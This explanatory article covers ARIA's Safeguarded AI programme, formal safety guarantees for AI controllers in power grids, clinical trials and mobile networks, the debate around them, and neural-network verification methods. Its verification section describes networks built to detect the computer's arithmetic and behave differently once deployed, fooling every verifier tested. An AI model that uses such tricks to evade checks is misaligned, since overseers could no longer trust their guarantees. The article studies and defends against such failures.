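# Safety Guarantees for AI in Power Grids, Clinical Trials and Telecommunications Networks

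## What the AI would control, and where the call for guarantees came from

A safety guarantee for an AI system is a proof that the system will stay within stated limits, or a justified upper bound on the probability that it won't, provided the world behaves as a stated mathematical model describes. Regulators have long expected something similar for aircraft and nuclear plants. Since 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, has paid teams to find out whether AI can meet a similar standard. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's overview page, lists energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunication networks as places to try. The three have little in common as technologies, but in each, people make a steady stream of decisions about a system with many interacting parts, and a mistake can hurt people who had no say in the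 decision.

### The decisions

An electricity grid's wires store almost no energy, so generation has to match demand from one second to the next. When it doesn't, the frequency of the alternating current drifts, and past a certain point equipment disconnects to protect itself. Operators in control rooms watch thousands of readings and decide which power stations run, how much they generate, and where the power flows. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) describes how, for safety, they pay for "spinning reserves", plants that run below capacity so that they can respond at once, and often keep coal or gas plants on when renewable power is abundant. David Dalrymple, the software engineer who launched the ARIA programme, puts the cost of balancing the British grid at more than £3 billion a year. Homes at the edge of the grid add newer decisions about when to charge a car or a battery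 and when to run a heat pump.

The designers of a clinical trial make most of the decisions before the first participant enrols. They decide who may join, how many people they need, which doses to compare, what outcome counts as success and when to stop early. Some trials are adaptive, meaning that their rules let the team make changes as results come in, such as dropping a dose or assigning more new participants to the treatment that looks better. A poor design can make a useless drug look effective or miss a good one, and either way it exposes people to risk for little benefit.

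A mobile network shares a limited band of radio frequencies among many phones. Many times a second, its base stations assign each phone a slice of frequency and time and point the radio beams. Less often, the network chooses which cells to put to sleep to save energy when traffic is light. The radio access network (the base stations and their radio links to phones) uses 70 to 80% of a deployment's energy, according to the Bayes Centre, the University of Edinburgh's hub for data science and AI. Putting cells to sleep therefore saves substantial money, but doing so at the wrong moment leaves people with slow service or none.

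### Advice and control

AI can take part in these decisions in two ways. In decision support, the software recommends and a person decides. In closed-loop control, the software observes the system, acts on it, observes the result and acts again, without a person approving each step.

On a grid, a program that forecasts tomorrow's demand and proposes which plants to run is decision support. *GradMAP* (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026) instead simulates direct control, with a thousand small neural networks that each set the power of one household device every 15 minutes using only local readings.

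Telecommunications also has both. The *Tutorial on Closed-Loop and Application-Aware Digital Twins for Future Wireless Networks* (2026) describes an operator who tests a new sleep policy on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network, to see how it affects energy use, data rates and delay, and then decides whether to use it. By contrast, the controller in *SLA-Safe Energy Control for AI-Native NG-RAN Using Stability-Aware Constrained PPO* (2026) reads cell load, queues and the number of active users and itself picks active mode, light sleep or deep sleep. Closed loops of this sort have already been tested in the field. In a large trial reported in *Towards AI-Native RAN* (2025), an AI system used data sampled every 15 minutes to predict traffic and adjust the thresholds for energy saving. It saved 26.6% of energy, about five percentage points more than conventional methods without AI.

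Lindus Health (2025), a company that runs clinical trials, announced a decision-support tool that would recommend good practice to the researchers who design them. A closed-loop algorithm would instead adjust the share of new participants assigned to each treatment as results arrive, without a committee reviewing the change first.

The difference changes what a guarantee has to cover, because a person can still turn down a bad recommendation, but a closed-loop system has to catch errors itself. In *Safeguarded AI*, the ARIA programme's revised thesis from May 2026, Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, describes certified decision support as a planning tool whose recommendations carry checkable guarantees relative to a formal model. For closed loops, the thesis describes a larger package with a main controller, a run-time monitor that watches the working system, and a backup controller.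 The guarantee has to hold for all three acting together.

### World model, specification, verifier

Besides the AI itself, a guaranteed-safe system needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. For a street of homes with solar panels and batteries, the world model is the set of equations that give the voltage at every house for any pattern of charging and sunshine, along with a description of how much demand and sunshine can vary. The safety specification states precisely what is acceptable, for instance that the voltage stays within 5% of its nominal value except with some very small probability. The verifier is the procedure that checks whether the controller, placed inside the world model, meets the specification. A successful check rests on a proof certificate, which in the project list of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* means a quickly checkable argument that the controller and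 the world model together satisfy the specification. If the equations leave out something that matters, the proof is still correct for the model but may not hold for the real street. Dalrymple therefore wants operators to keep monitoring after deployment to see whether conditions still match the model.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding thesis, combines these parts into a "gatekeeper", an AI that works out the consequences of another AI's actions and lets it act only within agreed limits. The most capable general-purpose models ("frontier" models) would search for proofs, train the controller into a form that is easier to verify, and help experts write the world model and the specification. A proof checker, a program that engineers have formally verified, would then decide whether each proof is valid. People would have to trust this checker, but not the AI that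 found the proof. They would also have to audit the world model and the specification carefully, since no proof can show that those describe the right thing.

Dalrymple objects that ordinary testing covers only a sample of possible inputs. Evaluators ask a model a finite list of questions, or skilled attackers try to make it misbehave, and a clean result gives little confidence about inputs that nobody tried. In his example from the grid, a transformer overheats in an unexpected heatwave just as cloud cuts solar output, a combination that no test included. A proof could cover an infinite family of starting conditions, though only those that the world model contains.

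### The programme and its call for applications

ARIA backed the programme with £59 million. Dalrymple published the first version of the thesis in February 2024 and built the programme around three objections he expected: that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that training an AI to satisfy such a specification would not be competitive, and that even if it were, mainstream AI would spread through the economy instead. The programme funded one strand for each objection: tooling, machine learning and applications, respectively.

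The third objection mattered to him for strategic reasons. He hoped that rival developers and governments would agree to use very powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. In his simplified game-theoretic model, they would agree only if the safe route took less than 15 years and earned more than 5% of what unconstrained AI could earn in the meantime. Someone therefore had to show that the safe route could make money. Because of early feedback, ARIA also decided to consult possible users sooner than it had planned.

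The call for applications, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), opened on 7 August 2024 with £5.4 million for about ten teams. Its stated aim was to challenge the view that AI with safety guarantees would have no more economic value than mainstream AI. In the first phase, lasting 12 to 15 months, the teams would learn what customers needed, collect data or simulators, write models and specifications by hand, and arrange them as a "curriculum" of test problems from easy to hard. A second phase (£8.4 million in the call's summary, £8.2 million further on) would pay two to four teams to build a proof of concept and then a deployable product. ARIA hoped that an operator would be using one of these products in practice by 2028.

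ARIA listed seven conditions for a suitable domain:

1. Its problems come in graded sizes, so that a team can start small and add parts.
2. The science is settled, and the difficulty lies in the number of moving parts or, less ideally, in the cost of computing.
3. Small differences in starting conditions do not swamp the prediction.
4. Unreliability is what now keeps AI out.
5. The data are free of systematic bias, or the team has a plan for dealing with it.
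6. Full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.
7. Somebody already handles the problem by an approximate or costly method, which gives a baseline for comparison.

Power grids fit this list best. Their operators have relied on well-established physics and mathematical models for decades, as Zhou and colleagues point out. Clinical trials fit the second condition less well, because a trial is run to settle an open scientific question. A team can still model how a given design would perform under each possible answer.

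For telecommunications, the fourth condition is the doubtful one. The mobile industry's trade body, GSMA, reports in *Energy Implications of AI for mobile operators* (2026) that live deployments of power management, predictive maintenance and similar tools have cut energy use by 5 to 15%. Most operators are still at an early stage, and GSMA lists trust, interoperability and robust change control among the things they need before they can scale up. Even so, mainstream AI is already a working competitor there, and a guarantee would have to add enough value beyond the savings some operators already get to justify its cost.

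### The pilots

ARIA chose nine teams, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Not all of them worked in the three sectors. The start-up HASH, for example, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built models of their work.

Two pilots, SAINTES at the University of Exeter and SAGEflex at Oxford, concerned energy. SAGEflex ran from February 2025 to May 2026, according to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex*. It dealt with devices at the edge of the grid. Great Britain will soon have millions of them, too many for a central computer to dispatch. The project's leader, Thomas Morstyn, proposed multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many small controllers learn by trial and error to act locally and still work together. The Oxford team said the industry had not adopted the method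 because the method lacked safety guarantees, and set out to develop rigorous specifications, a curriculum of test problems and a software platform.

The group's project page, PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, lists two key outputs. One shows that data centres could help to steady the grid's frequency by capping the power of their processors. The other is the GradMAP study, in which Zhou and colleagues simulated 1,000 homes on a standard test network, each with a battery, a heat pump or a small generator. They trained controllers on a year of data, with a penalty for pushing voltages out of bounds, and tested them on the following month. On one test day, controllers trained without the penalty overshot the permitted voltage range by up to 3.62% of nominal voltage. With the penalty, the worst overshoot fell to 0.95%, and the day's operating cost rose from $4,452 to $4,724. Over the whole month,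 the trained controllers cost about 12% less than a naive baseline. This is a useful result about learning, but it isn't a guarantee, because the penalty made violations smaller without ruling them out, and the study puts no bound on how large they could be.

Lindus Health worked on trial design with Nobuko Yoshida's computer science group at Oxford. In April 2025, at the start of the project, the company announced plans for a tool that would use mathematical proof to back its recommendations to researchers, with the aim of shorter set-up times, lower costs and greater accuracy. The announcement does not specify what would make a recommendation "safe", and defining that is most of the difficulty for a trial.

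The telecommunications pilot went to Net AI, an Edinburgh spin-out that forecasts traffic across thousands of antennas so that operators can save energy. The Bayes Centre reports that Net AI used ARIA's money to build synthetic network data and realistic test environments, where operators can try out AI decisions before applying them to a live network. This is work towards a world model, as described above. The Bayes Centre also credits Net AI's tools with typical cuts of 10 to 35% in radio network energy, and up to 60% at some quiet antennas, but it doesn't explain how these were measured. The forecasting engine has one safety-relevant feature, a deliberate bias against underestimating demand, because an underestimate hurts service while an overestimate only wastes power.

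### The change of direction

ARIA changed course twice before any pilot could move on to a product. In its interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained why he had stopped the machine-learning strand, an £18 million award, shortly before applications closed. Every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that general-purpose models would soon have, by default, the abilities he had wanted a dedicated team to develop, and that he would probably not have picked a winner. ARIA moved the money into tooling.

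Early in 2026 ARIA also cancelled the second phase of the applications strand. The current programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, again gives the pace of AI as the reason. ARIA had wanted the applications to demonstrate a way to deploy powerful AI with far less risk than open chat access to a general-purpose model. The plan assumed that developers might keep the most dangerous models off the open market, and ARIA concluded that events had proved this assumption wrong. According to Ammann's thesis, the programme also changed direction because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

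Neither reason was a judgment of the pilots' work. ARIA let all of them run to their scheduled end and considered extensions for a few that had made exceptional progress. But the cancellation ended the plan for a later phase that would have brought a product to an operator, so the claim the call was meant to challenge, that guaranteed-safe AI adds no economic value, remains untested in these sectors.

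The programme turned to cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects that use AI to help prove software and hardware secure. In 2024 ARIA had left verified software out of the applications call, reasoning that the AI community already considered it possible and valuable. By 2026 AI's growing ability to attack computer systems had made verified software urgent, and Dalrymple noted that feedback comes much faster in information technology than in physical infrastructure.

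Ammann's thesis keeps the original sectors as targets for later, as the tools mature. Energy and telecommunications are still included, for decision support and automated control. Clinical-trial optimisation now comes under scientific modelling, where the goal is models that people can audit rather than certified autonomy. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether it will call for applications again before then.

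## What a safety guarantee asserts and what it assumes

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) formally defines an AI system with a safety guarantee. The AI controller is a policy, a rule that picks the next action based on everything the controller has observed and done so far. The world model takes the current state and an action and returns what may happen next. The safety specification gives each pairing of a controller and a world model a score between 0 and 1. In the simplest case, the score is the probability that nothing unacceptable happens. The verifier computes the score, or a range that contains it. The system has a safety guarantee if that score, or the whole range, lies within limits that somebody has declared permissible.

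A safety guarantee asserts that a controller running inside the world model meets the specification, either always or with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ (delta) is a stated risk. Suppose a controller manages the batteries on a street, and the specification is that the voltage stays within limits for a year. If the verifier puts the probability of meeting the specification between 0.9992 and 1, the controller passes when δ is one in a thousand but not when δ is one in ten thousand. It may well be safe enough to meet the stricter limit, but the verifier couldn't narrow the range enough to show it.

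The model may also leave some probabilities unspecified. Weather records give decent probabilities for cloud, but perhaps nobody knows how likely a household is to plug in its car at six o'clock. The definition therefore lets the model return a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the controller has to meet the specification under every distribution in the set.

These guarantees hold only relative to the model, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for cases where the model may be wrong. If the chance of a model error is at most ε at each step, a proof of safety over n steps supports a real-world probability of safety of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A controller that acts every 15 minutes takes 35,040 steps a year. If the chance of model error is one in a million per step, a perfect proof supports at least a 96.6% chance of a safe year. If it is one in ten thousand,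 the lower bound is only 3%. The true chance of a safe year may be far higher, since many modelling errors do no harm, but the proof does not show that it is.

### Three strengths of guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues accept three forms of guarantee, and Ammann gives examples of each in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). The strongest is a proof that covers every input, for instance that two subsystems will never operate at the same time. The next strongest is a sound bound on a probability, for instance that there is at most a 1% chance that a component's temperature will exceed 15°C while it operates. "Sound" means the true probability is never higher than the stated figure.

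The weakest form is an estimate that would converge on a correct bound if the verifier ran for long enough. Its current answer may be 1%, and this may be wrong because the search hasn't yet reached some rare cluster of bad outcomes. Ammann says that the estimate becomes more trustworthy with more computation, but at any given moment nobody knows how far off it is. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and put such estimates at 6 and 7. They say that a strong guarantee needs at least level 8, where the verifier also measures how much of the system's possible behaviour it has yet to cover. An estimate without that measure is not much help to a grid operator who has to decide today whether to switch a controller on.

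A test record, like the one for the GradMAP controllers, is weaker than any of these because it gives no bound on future behavior. A reliability figure is closer to a guarantee, since it is also a probability, but engineers get it by counting failures. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, stresses that such a figure applies to a product only in a particular environment. Software doesn't wear out, and its failures look random only because its inputs arrive unpredictably, so the figure no longer applies in a new environment with different inputs.

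A guarantee also does not assert that the model is true, though some advocates have wanted it to. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) asked for harm to be "impossible according to the laws of physics". In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued that building AI to provably meet human requirements is the only path that guarantees control of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas. Much of the later disagreement is about these stronger claims.

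### What testing alone would take

Suppose an operator wants to show, only by running a controller and watching it, that it fails dangerously less than once in 100 million hours. If these failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ (lambda) per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). For 95% confidence, the test must be long enough that a controller exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of completing it without a failure. Setting e^(−λT) to 0.05 gives λT = ln 20, or about 3, a result statisticians call the rule of three. With λ at one in 100 million, T is 300 million hours, or about 34,000 years for one system. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same number of hours, and 460 million for 99% confidence. If a failure occurs during the test, the operator needs even longer.

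Ten thousand identical controllers running at once would accumulate the required hours in under three and a half years, and a large mobile operator has that many base stations. But Ladkin and Littlewood allow these hours to be added together only if the operator notices every failure and future inputs follow exactly the same distribution as past ones. The copies also have to fail independently, which they won't if the same storm hits all of them. After any fix, Littlewood's conservative advice is to treat the program as new and restart the count. If the operator retrains the controller every month, 10,000 copies accumulate only about 7.3 million hours before each restart. That is enough to show a rate below one failure in 2.4 million hours, but the target rate is about 40 times lower.

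Finding and fixing faults one by one isn't enough to support a safety guarantee either. Littlewood cites data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years. Testers find the common faults first, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less.

The NASA engineers Butler and Finelli had made the general case in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a common aviation target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, and calculated that testers would wait about 1.14 million years for one failure on a single unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units. They also found that the wait is much shorter for slow systems that testers can run quickly. If a system makes one decision an hour and each takes a tenth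 of a second to test, the wait drops to 32 years, and with one decision a day it drops to 16 months. They warned that these figures are optimistic, because slow systems usually take longer to test per decision. Still, scheduling power stations and putting mobile network cells to sleep are slow tasks compared with flight control, and a thousand computers could share the tests.

Testing a year of decisions in an afternoon requires a simulator, though, and the result holds only as far as the simulator is accurate. At this level of reliability, the tester relies on a world model, as the prover does, but checks only a sample of the situations it can produce.

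### The dispute over physical systems

The case for proof rests on the premises that people can write down what safety means, that the world model covers every effect that matters, that somebody can find the proof, and that the system in the field is the one the proof describes.

Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds have criticized these premises at length. Dickson did so in a 2024 essay, which Ammann quotes and answers. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a popular software-testing tool, gave a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. (Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check that a system meets its specification.) Omohundro and Hatfield-Dodds joined the discussion under Ammann's reply.

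Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harm" is a vague word, and that a measurable substitute for it may diverge from what people mean once a capable system starts to optimise for it. Ammann quotes a blunter objection from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, that nobody can prove safety in an open world because that would take perfect knowledge of one's own ignorance. She proposes a narrower goal, a specification that defines the states a system must not enter in one particular setting without trying to define human values in general. She doesn't think this approach is promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open.

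Hatfield-Dodds replied that it was "risible" to claim that anyone will specify and verify non-trivial safety properties. This may be fair for general-purpose AI, but it is too strong for machines with a defined job. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that control engineers routinely write safety specifications, for example to keep robots from colliding or a drone inside a safe region.

Most of the argument is about the world model, which has to cover every effect that matters. Dickson holds that any proof will describe only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world, and that it would need detailed and complete data about the starting conditions. His example is the craft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers had verified its onboard software, but nobody had proved that the craft would land, or that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the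 computer. Hatfield-Dodds says that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody then has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time listing what could go wrong and why. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about the dangers of superintelligence, likewise warns that a proof may not govern what an AI really does, because we might be wrong about how the world works.

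Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that puts a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees is correct whether the true value is 20 or 45. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation. It allows everything that can really happen, along with some things that can't, so a proof that covers everything the model allows also covers the real system. The model can also start from a range of values instead of exact data. The drawback is that the controller has to stay safe against events that will never occur, and it may have to give up useful actions to do so.

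The two sides disagree most directly about machines that synthesise DNA. Hatfield-Dodds objects that such a machine could not prove each sequence harmless to people without a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson argues that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating an entire human body. Omohundro answers that he and Tegmark meant something much simpler, in which a biosafety board lists the permitted sequences and the machine provably refuses all others. That would be feasible, but the objection still stands because the 2024 definition paper, which Omohundro co-wrote, also proposes an AI that would verify that the risk of harm from a given sequence stays below a bound.

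Ammann defends a version of this stronger idea. She says we can rule out infection by checking that no pairing of one of the virus's proteins with a protein on the surface of human cells could let the virus in. She admits that this test would also reject some helpful gene therapies, and that the wider defence system she imagines is beyond current capabilities.

Dickson also accuses the advocates of promising failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe replies that the specification can itself contain probabilities of harmful outcomes. The definition clearly supports Martinez Suñe on this point, though Tegmark's talk does not.

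Hatfield-Dodds further argued in the discussion that run-time monitoring, which Ammann recommends, would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This objection works against a claim that physics rules out the harm, but not against a conditional guarantee, because the monitor checks whether the condition still holds. He also doubted that anyone can build overapproximations tight enough to be useful, and asked to see a demonstration project. A defender answered that ARIA and others were already funding projects that should serve as tests. ARIA cancelled its second phase, so Hatfield-Dodds's challenge remains unanswered for these sectors.

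Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. He adds that a proof which treats a computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers is worthless, because rounding causes bugs in practice. Ammann largely agrees that the models are too large, but says that nobody needs to prove anything about their internal workings. In Omohundro's version of this approach, the AI can compute however it likes, as long as each solution comes with a proof that the gatekeeper can check with little computation.

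Dickson accepts that AI will help to find proofs, but thinks the bottleneck is the earlier work of modelling and specification. Dickson was right about the proofs. When Ammann wrote, success rates on a standard test of automated theorem proving had risen from 26% to 63% in a year, and AI has improved far beyond that since. It is harder to judge whether modelling will be the bottleneck. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft models and look for counterexamples while human experts audit the results, so progress may depend on how fast the experts can work.

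Dickson also expects any guarantee to cover only short periods. Ammann sees no great harm in this, because an operator can verify a controller for a limited time and switch to a safe mode if nobody renews the proof before that time ends. Shorter periods make each proof easier to find but don't make the model more accurate. 365 daily proofs leave the same accumulated model error as one proof for the year, unless the operator checks the model against new data when renewing them.

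**Matching the proof to the machine.** Dickson asks how anyone would know that a machine matches the one described in the proof and has no hidden backdoor or manufacturing fault. Ammann proposes tamper-resistant hardware and cryptographic methods that tie a certificate to a particular system. She accepts that people would need to be able to trust the hardware.

An anecdote from Ladkin and Littlewood suggests that honest mistakes are as much of a worry as sabotage. The developer of a moderately critical piece of software had tried to avoid any dependence on satellite positioning signals, and assured the assessors that there was none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. A proof based on the developer's description would have left out this dependence.

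### Which objections carry over to engineered networks

The critics' complaint that the underlying science doesn't exist is much weaker for power grids and mobile networks, because engineers designed transformers and base stations and have equations for how they behave. The critics' main examples are pathogens and whole human bodies, which nobody designed or fully understands. Ammann thinks guarantees suit fields with solid science and little chaos, and names electrical grids as a good fit.

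Hatfield-Dodds makes a related criticism that advocates discuss closed, well-understood systems when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but powerful general AI when arguing that they are important. This is a fair criticism of the wider research agenda, but it matters less to a network operator, who only needs guarantees to be feasible for the network.

Other objections still apply. The people who use a network are no easier to model than anyone else. Ammann accepts human behaviour in a model only where individual choices average out over large numbers. That is true of a million kettles, but not of a million car chargers that all start when the cheap night tariff begins, or of an attacker. The verifier can assume that any such behaviour is possible and require safety in every case, but then the controller may have to hold back so much capacity that it saves no money. Operators also have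 much less data on what happens in homes and street cabinets than in large substations. Matching the proof to the equipment may well be harder when the equipment is spread over thousands of sites than when it is one machine in a laboratory.

In clinical trials, the critics' objection applies in full if the model must predict what a new drug will do inside a patient. A guarantee that limits how often the trial's design leads to a wrong conclusion can avoid the objection by covering every effect the drug might have, including none. It doesn't require a theory of how the drug works, but it still makes assumptions about how patients join the trial and how doctors measure the outcome.

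### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The verifier takes the risk limit δ as given. In the street example, the same controller with the same proof passes at one limit and not at another, and mathematics cannot show which limit is right. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition requires the specification to encode society's criteria for risk, ideally chosen by "collective deliberation". Littlewood writes that the limit depends on what society regards as an acceptable risk, and that regulators normally make that judgment on society's behalf after weighing costs and benefits.

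Failure limits differ enormously between systems. Littlewood reports that the software-based protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station had to fail no more than once in a thousand demands. He gives a limit of one failure in a billion flight hours for aircraft flight control, and has seen one failure in a trillion hours mentioned for some railway applications. The limits depend partly on how often each system has to act and what other protection is available if it fails.

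A single number also omits how harm is distributed across accidents and people. Ten thousand short power cuts and one long regional blackout can have the same expected cost, but people may tolerate only the short cuts. Dalrymple and colleagues mention the societal risk curve, which sets a separate limit on the yearly frequency of accidents of each size. The curve doesn't specify who bears the risk. A controller could meet every limit for the country as a whole and still concentrate the power cuts in a few villages at the end of a long line, unless the specification forbids it.

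A formal guarantee makes these choices easier to see. The developer has to state the risk limit and every assumption behind the proof, and the regulator or the public can challenge any of them. This matters because the company that saves money by tightening an operating margin is usually not the one that loses power when the margin is too small.

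## Proving properties of a learned controller before it is used

After someone sets the risk limit, the verifier must show that the controller meets it. When the controller is a neural network, engineers can bound its output, find a mathematical function that certifies how the whole system behaves over time, or correct each action before it takes effect. A home battery controlled by a tiny neural network can illustrate each method.

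### Bounding a network's output

Each neuron in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. The most common function, ReLU (rectified linear unit), leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. After training, the weights stay fixed, so the network is a long formula that mathematicians can prove things about.

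Suppose the battery must never charge at more than 4 kW. The controller's only input is x, the house's surplus solar power, which lies between 0 and 6 kW. The network has two neurons, h₁ and h₂, and its output is the charging power p:

h₁ = ReLU(x)  h₂ = ReLU(x − 3)  p = h₁ − h₂

This controller charges the battery with any surplus power, up to 3 kW. A person can easily see this because the network has only two neurons, but checking a network with thousands requires a verifier.

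Interval propagation, the method that needs the least computation, passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If x lies between 0 and 6, then h₁ lies between 0 and 6 and h₂ between 0 and 3. The upper bound on p is the largest h₁ minus the smallest h₂, which is 6 kW. That is over the limit, so the proof fails even though the controller is safe. The bound is too high because interval arithmetic does not account for both neurons depending on the same x. It combines h₁ = 6, which requires a surplus of 6 kW, with h₂ = 0, which requires a surplus of 3 kW or less.

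Branch and bound fixes this by cutting the input range into pieces and bounding each one separately. For x between 0 and 3, h₂ is always zero and p is at most 3, so that piece is within the 4 kW limit. For x between 3 and 6, the bound is still 6. Cutting that piece in half lowers the bound to 4.5 kW on each side, and halving again lowers it to 3.75. The whole range is now covered by five pieces, each with a bound under 4 kW, which completes the proof. If the controller had broken the limit for some input, cutting the range into smaller pieces would have narrowed down where.

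Linear bound propagation reduces the number of cuts needed by carrying a formula in x from layer to layer instead of two numbers, which gives tighter bounds. ReLU never returns less than its input, so h₂ is at least x − 3, and p is at most x − (x − 3) = 3 kW across the whole range, without any cuts. Large networks usually still need cuts, so the best tools search for the tightest linear bounds they can find and then either split the input range or treat a neuron's "on" and "off" states as separate cases.

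Engineers can also hand the network to a mixed-integer solver, a program that optimises over a mixture of ordinary numbers and yes-or-no switches. The second neuron needs one switch, a, which is 0 when the neuron is off and 1 when it is on:

h₂ ≥ 0  h₂ ≥ x − 3  h₂ ≤ 3a  h₂ ≤ x − 3a

With a = 0, these conditions force h₂ to be 0 and x to be at most 3. With a = 1, they force h₂ to equal x − 3. The solver then finds that the largest p satisfying them is exactly 3 kW. However, every neuron whose state the bounds don't determine adds another switch, and n switches have up to 2ⁿ combinations. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues note in *Clip-and-Verify* that verifying neural networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

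The finished proof covers every surplus from 0 to 6 kW, but not a faulty meter that reads 8.

### How far the tools have got

The best public measure of progress is the annual competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Thirteen tools attempted 3,373 problems in the main track, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor, and adds mixed-integer solving for smaller networks. It solved 3,164 problems, or 94%, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

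Verification has become much faster. One long-standing set of problems concerns networks, each with 300 neurons and five inputs, that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. The first attempts to verify them took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds each, and α,β-CROWN often proved a property in about two seconds.

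The networks ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million, but size did not reliably predict how hard a network was to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the largest network, an image classifier. Each of these properties concerned small changes to a single picture. On image transformers with at most 76,000 parameters, it proved only 123 of 200 properties, with a limit of 100 seconds for each. Kaulen also tested α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of classifiers that their developers had trained to be easier to verify. Even with 1,000 seconds for each property, it ran out of time on 2,994.

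Verifiers are complicated programs and make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, gave no such answers, and its developers had built it in two months with an AI coding agent, Claude Code. A false proof is harder to catch than a false counterexample, because the organisers accept a claim that a property holds unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the image transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems. The people who designed that set had already removed most of the problems with known counterexamples, so the set was very unlikely to expose a false proof.

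Rounding causes a further problem, as Hatfield-Dodds had complained. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the precision and order of the computer's arithmetic and behave differently once deployed. These networks fooled every verifier they were tested on. A margin like the 1 kW between the battery's limit and its true maximum would absorb ordinary rounding in an honestly built controller, but it would not protect against a supplier who exploits rounding.

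One remedy for bugs in the verifier is to make it write out a proof that a much simpler program can check. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes how the verifier Marabou does this. Marabou's original checker also used rounded arithmetic, so its results were open to the same doubts as the verifier's. Researchers have since built a formally certified checker that avoids rounding, which *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes as the first for neural network verification. VNN-COMP doesn't yet require such proofs, though Ladner and colleagues name them as a long-term goal.

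### Certificates for behaviour over time

A limit on each decision doesn't rule out harm that builds up over many decisions. A battery that always charges at a permitted power may still overheat by the end of the afternoon. Nobody can simulate every possible afternoon, but a certificate reduces the question of whether the battery could overheat on any of them to a condition that a verifier can check one state at a time.

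Engineers can prove that a system is stable, meaning that it returns to its intended operating point after a disturbance, by finding a Lyapunov function. This function is zero at the operating point, positive everywhere else, and falls as the system moves, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. If a controller halves the voltage error at every step, the square of the error is a Lyapunov function because it drops to a quarter each time. For complicated systems, these conditions often hold only within some distance of the operating point, so engineers must also show that the system starts inside that region.

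A barrier function is used to prove that a system never enters an unsafe state. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) gives three conditions for such a function, B, in a system that moves in steps: B is zero or less at every permitted start, it is positive in every unsafe state, and it never rises from one step to the next. From any permitted start, B therefore never becomes positive, so the system cannot reach an unsafe state.

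Let e be how many degrees warmer the battery is than its surroundings. In each 15-minute step, the battery loses a tenth of e and gains half a degree for every kilowatt of charging. The network proof showed that charging never exceeds 3 kW, so the next value of e is at most 0.9e + 1.5. The battery starts with e at 10 or less, and an e of 20 or more is unsafe. Let B be the amount by which e exceeds 15, or zero if it doesn't. B is then zero at every permitted start and at least 5 in every unsafe state. If e is at most 15, its next value is also at most 15. If e is above 15, the battery loses more than 1.5 degrees and gains at most 1.5, so B falls. B therefore stays at zero from any permitted start, and e never reaches 20, however long the battery runs.

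This proof depended on the tighter bound from the network proof. The 4 kW limit alone would not have ruled out the temperature getting ever closer to 20 degrees over time.

### Bounding the chance of harm

Many systems have no such hard limit, because a long enough run of bad luck could always push them into an unsafe state. A supermartingale certificate can still bound the probability of this happening. A supermartingale is a quantity that, on average, never rises from one step to the next, such as the wealth of a gambler who plays only fair or unfavourable games. If a function B of the system's state is never negative, never rises on average, and is at least 1 in every unsafe state, then the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the value of B at the start.

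The reason is Ville's inequality, which Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) also apply to deployed systems in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*. Suppose many gamblers each start with £1, can't go into debt, and stop if they reach £1,000. If their average wealth can't rise above £1, at most one in a thousand can reach £1,000.
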